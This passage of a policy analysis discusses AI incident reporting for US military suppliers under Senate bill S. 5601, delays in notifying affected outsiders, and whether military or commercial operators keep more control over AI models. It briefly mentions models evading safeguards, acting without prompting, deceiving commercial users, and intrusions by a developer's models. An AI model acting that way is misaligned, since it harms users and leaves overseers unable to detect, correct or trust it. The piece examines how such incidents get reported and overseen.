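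TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, makes the same point about the definition. It also criticizes the practices for neglecting outsiders, who were affected in about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies tell companies to notify outsiders and share timelines with them. But they set no general deadline, and companies can ignore the advice.

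### A reporting duty for military suppliers

A Senate bill, S. 5601, would impose deadlines on the largest AI suppliers to the US military. Senators Banks and Gillibrand introduced it on September 29, 2026. In late October it was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee, The Vanguard USA reported.

Senate bill S. 5601 covers companies that hold or seek defence contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A firm that builds on another developer's model could therefore have to report too.

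Suppliers would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of a model's weights. As Vincent describes the bill, they would have seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after discovering that the problem is material. They would also have to disclose past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without prompting, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

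This could give the Department much of the commercial experience it lacks. If a model started deceiving its commercial users, the Department would hear about it without encountering the fault itself. But both deadlines start only when the supplier discovers a problem. Anthropic took up to three months to discover the first three intrusions by its models, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that. A deadline could also give a company a reason to look less carefully for problems, although the regular certification makes that riskier.

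Under the bill, information also goes mainly from supplier to customer. A supplier that cannot see faults on an isolated network cannot report them. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a separate proposal under which both contractors and the Department's own staff could report AI incidents. Somebody would still have to pass those reports to the developer before it could correct its model.

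### Whose control is weaker?

Errors in military automation are deadlier than those in commercial automation, so a given loss of control matters more, but that doesn't mean developers lose more control. Military automation may still weaken control more if the model is out of its developer's reach.

A developer usually has less control over its model when the model runs on an isolated military network, mainly because of isolation and secrecy rather than automation. A bank that ran a model on its own isolated computers could leave the developer with similarly little control.

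Whether military or commercial operators have more control depends partly on how much time they have. Over months, the Department may have more control than most commercial customers. It can keep a tested version of a model, hold all the records and refuse an update. It also now requires some control over AI coding tools in writing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that suppliers must promise not to share the Department's prompts and must let designated authorities audit how people use the tools. A small company that buys a coding tool on standard terms is unlikely to get audit rights.

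Within a minute, however, a Patriot crew may have less control than almost any commercial operator, because they have the authority to hold fire but no time to check the computer's output. The Department's good records will help only later crews, and only if someone studies them.

Secrecy prevents a fair comparison of military and commercial settings. Researchers would need to know how often each system was used, how often it was wrong and how long people took to notice. AI companies publish selected figures, and their customers can complain in public. The US military does not publish even its current targeting doctrine, which is unclassified. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require the Department to keep records of how people selected targets so that others could later review the decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Those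 records might stay secret, but inspectors with clearance could use them.

AI-assisted programming would be an easier place to start. Military and commercial programmers do similar work with similar tools, and the Department now requires its software teams to record which models and versions they use. Researchers could plant the same faults in comparable projects in both settings, then measure how many faults each team found, how long that took, and how much other work the team had to stop.
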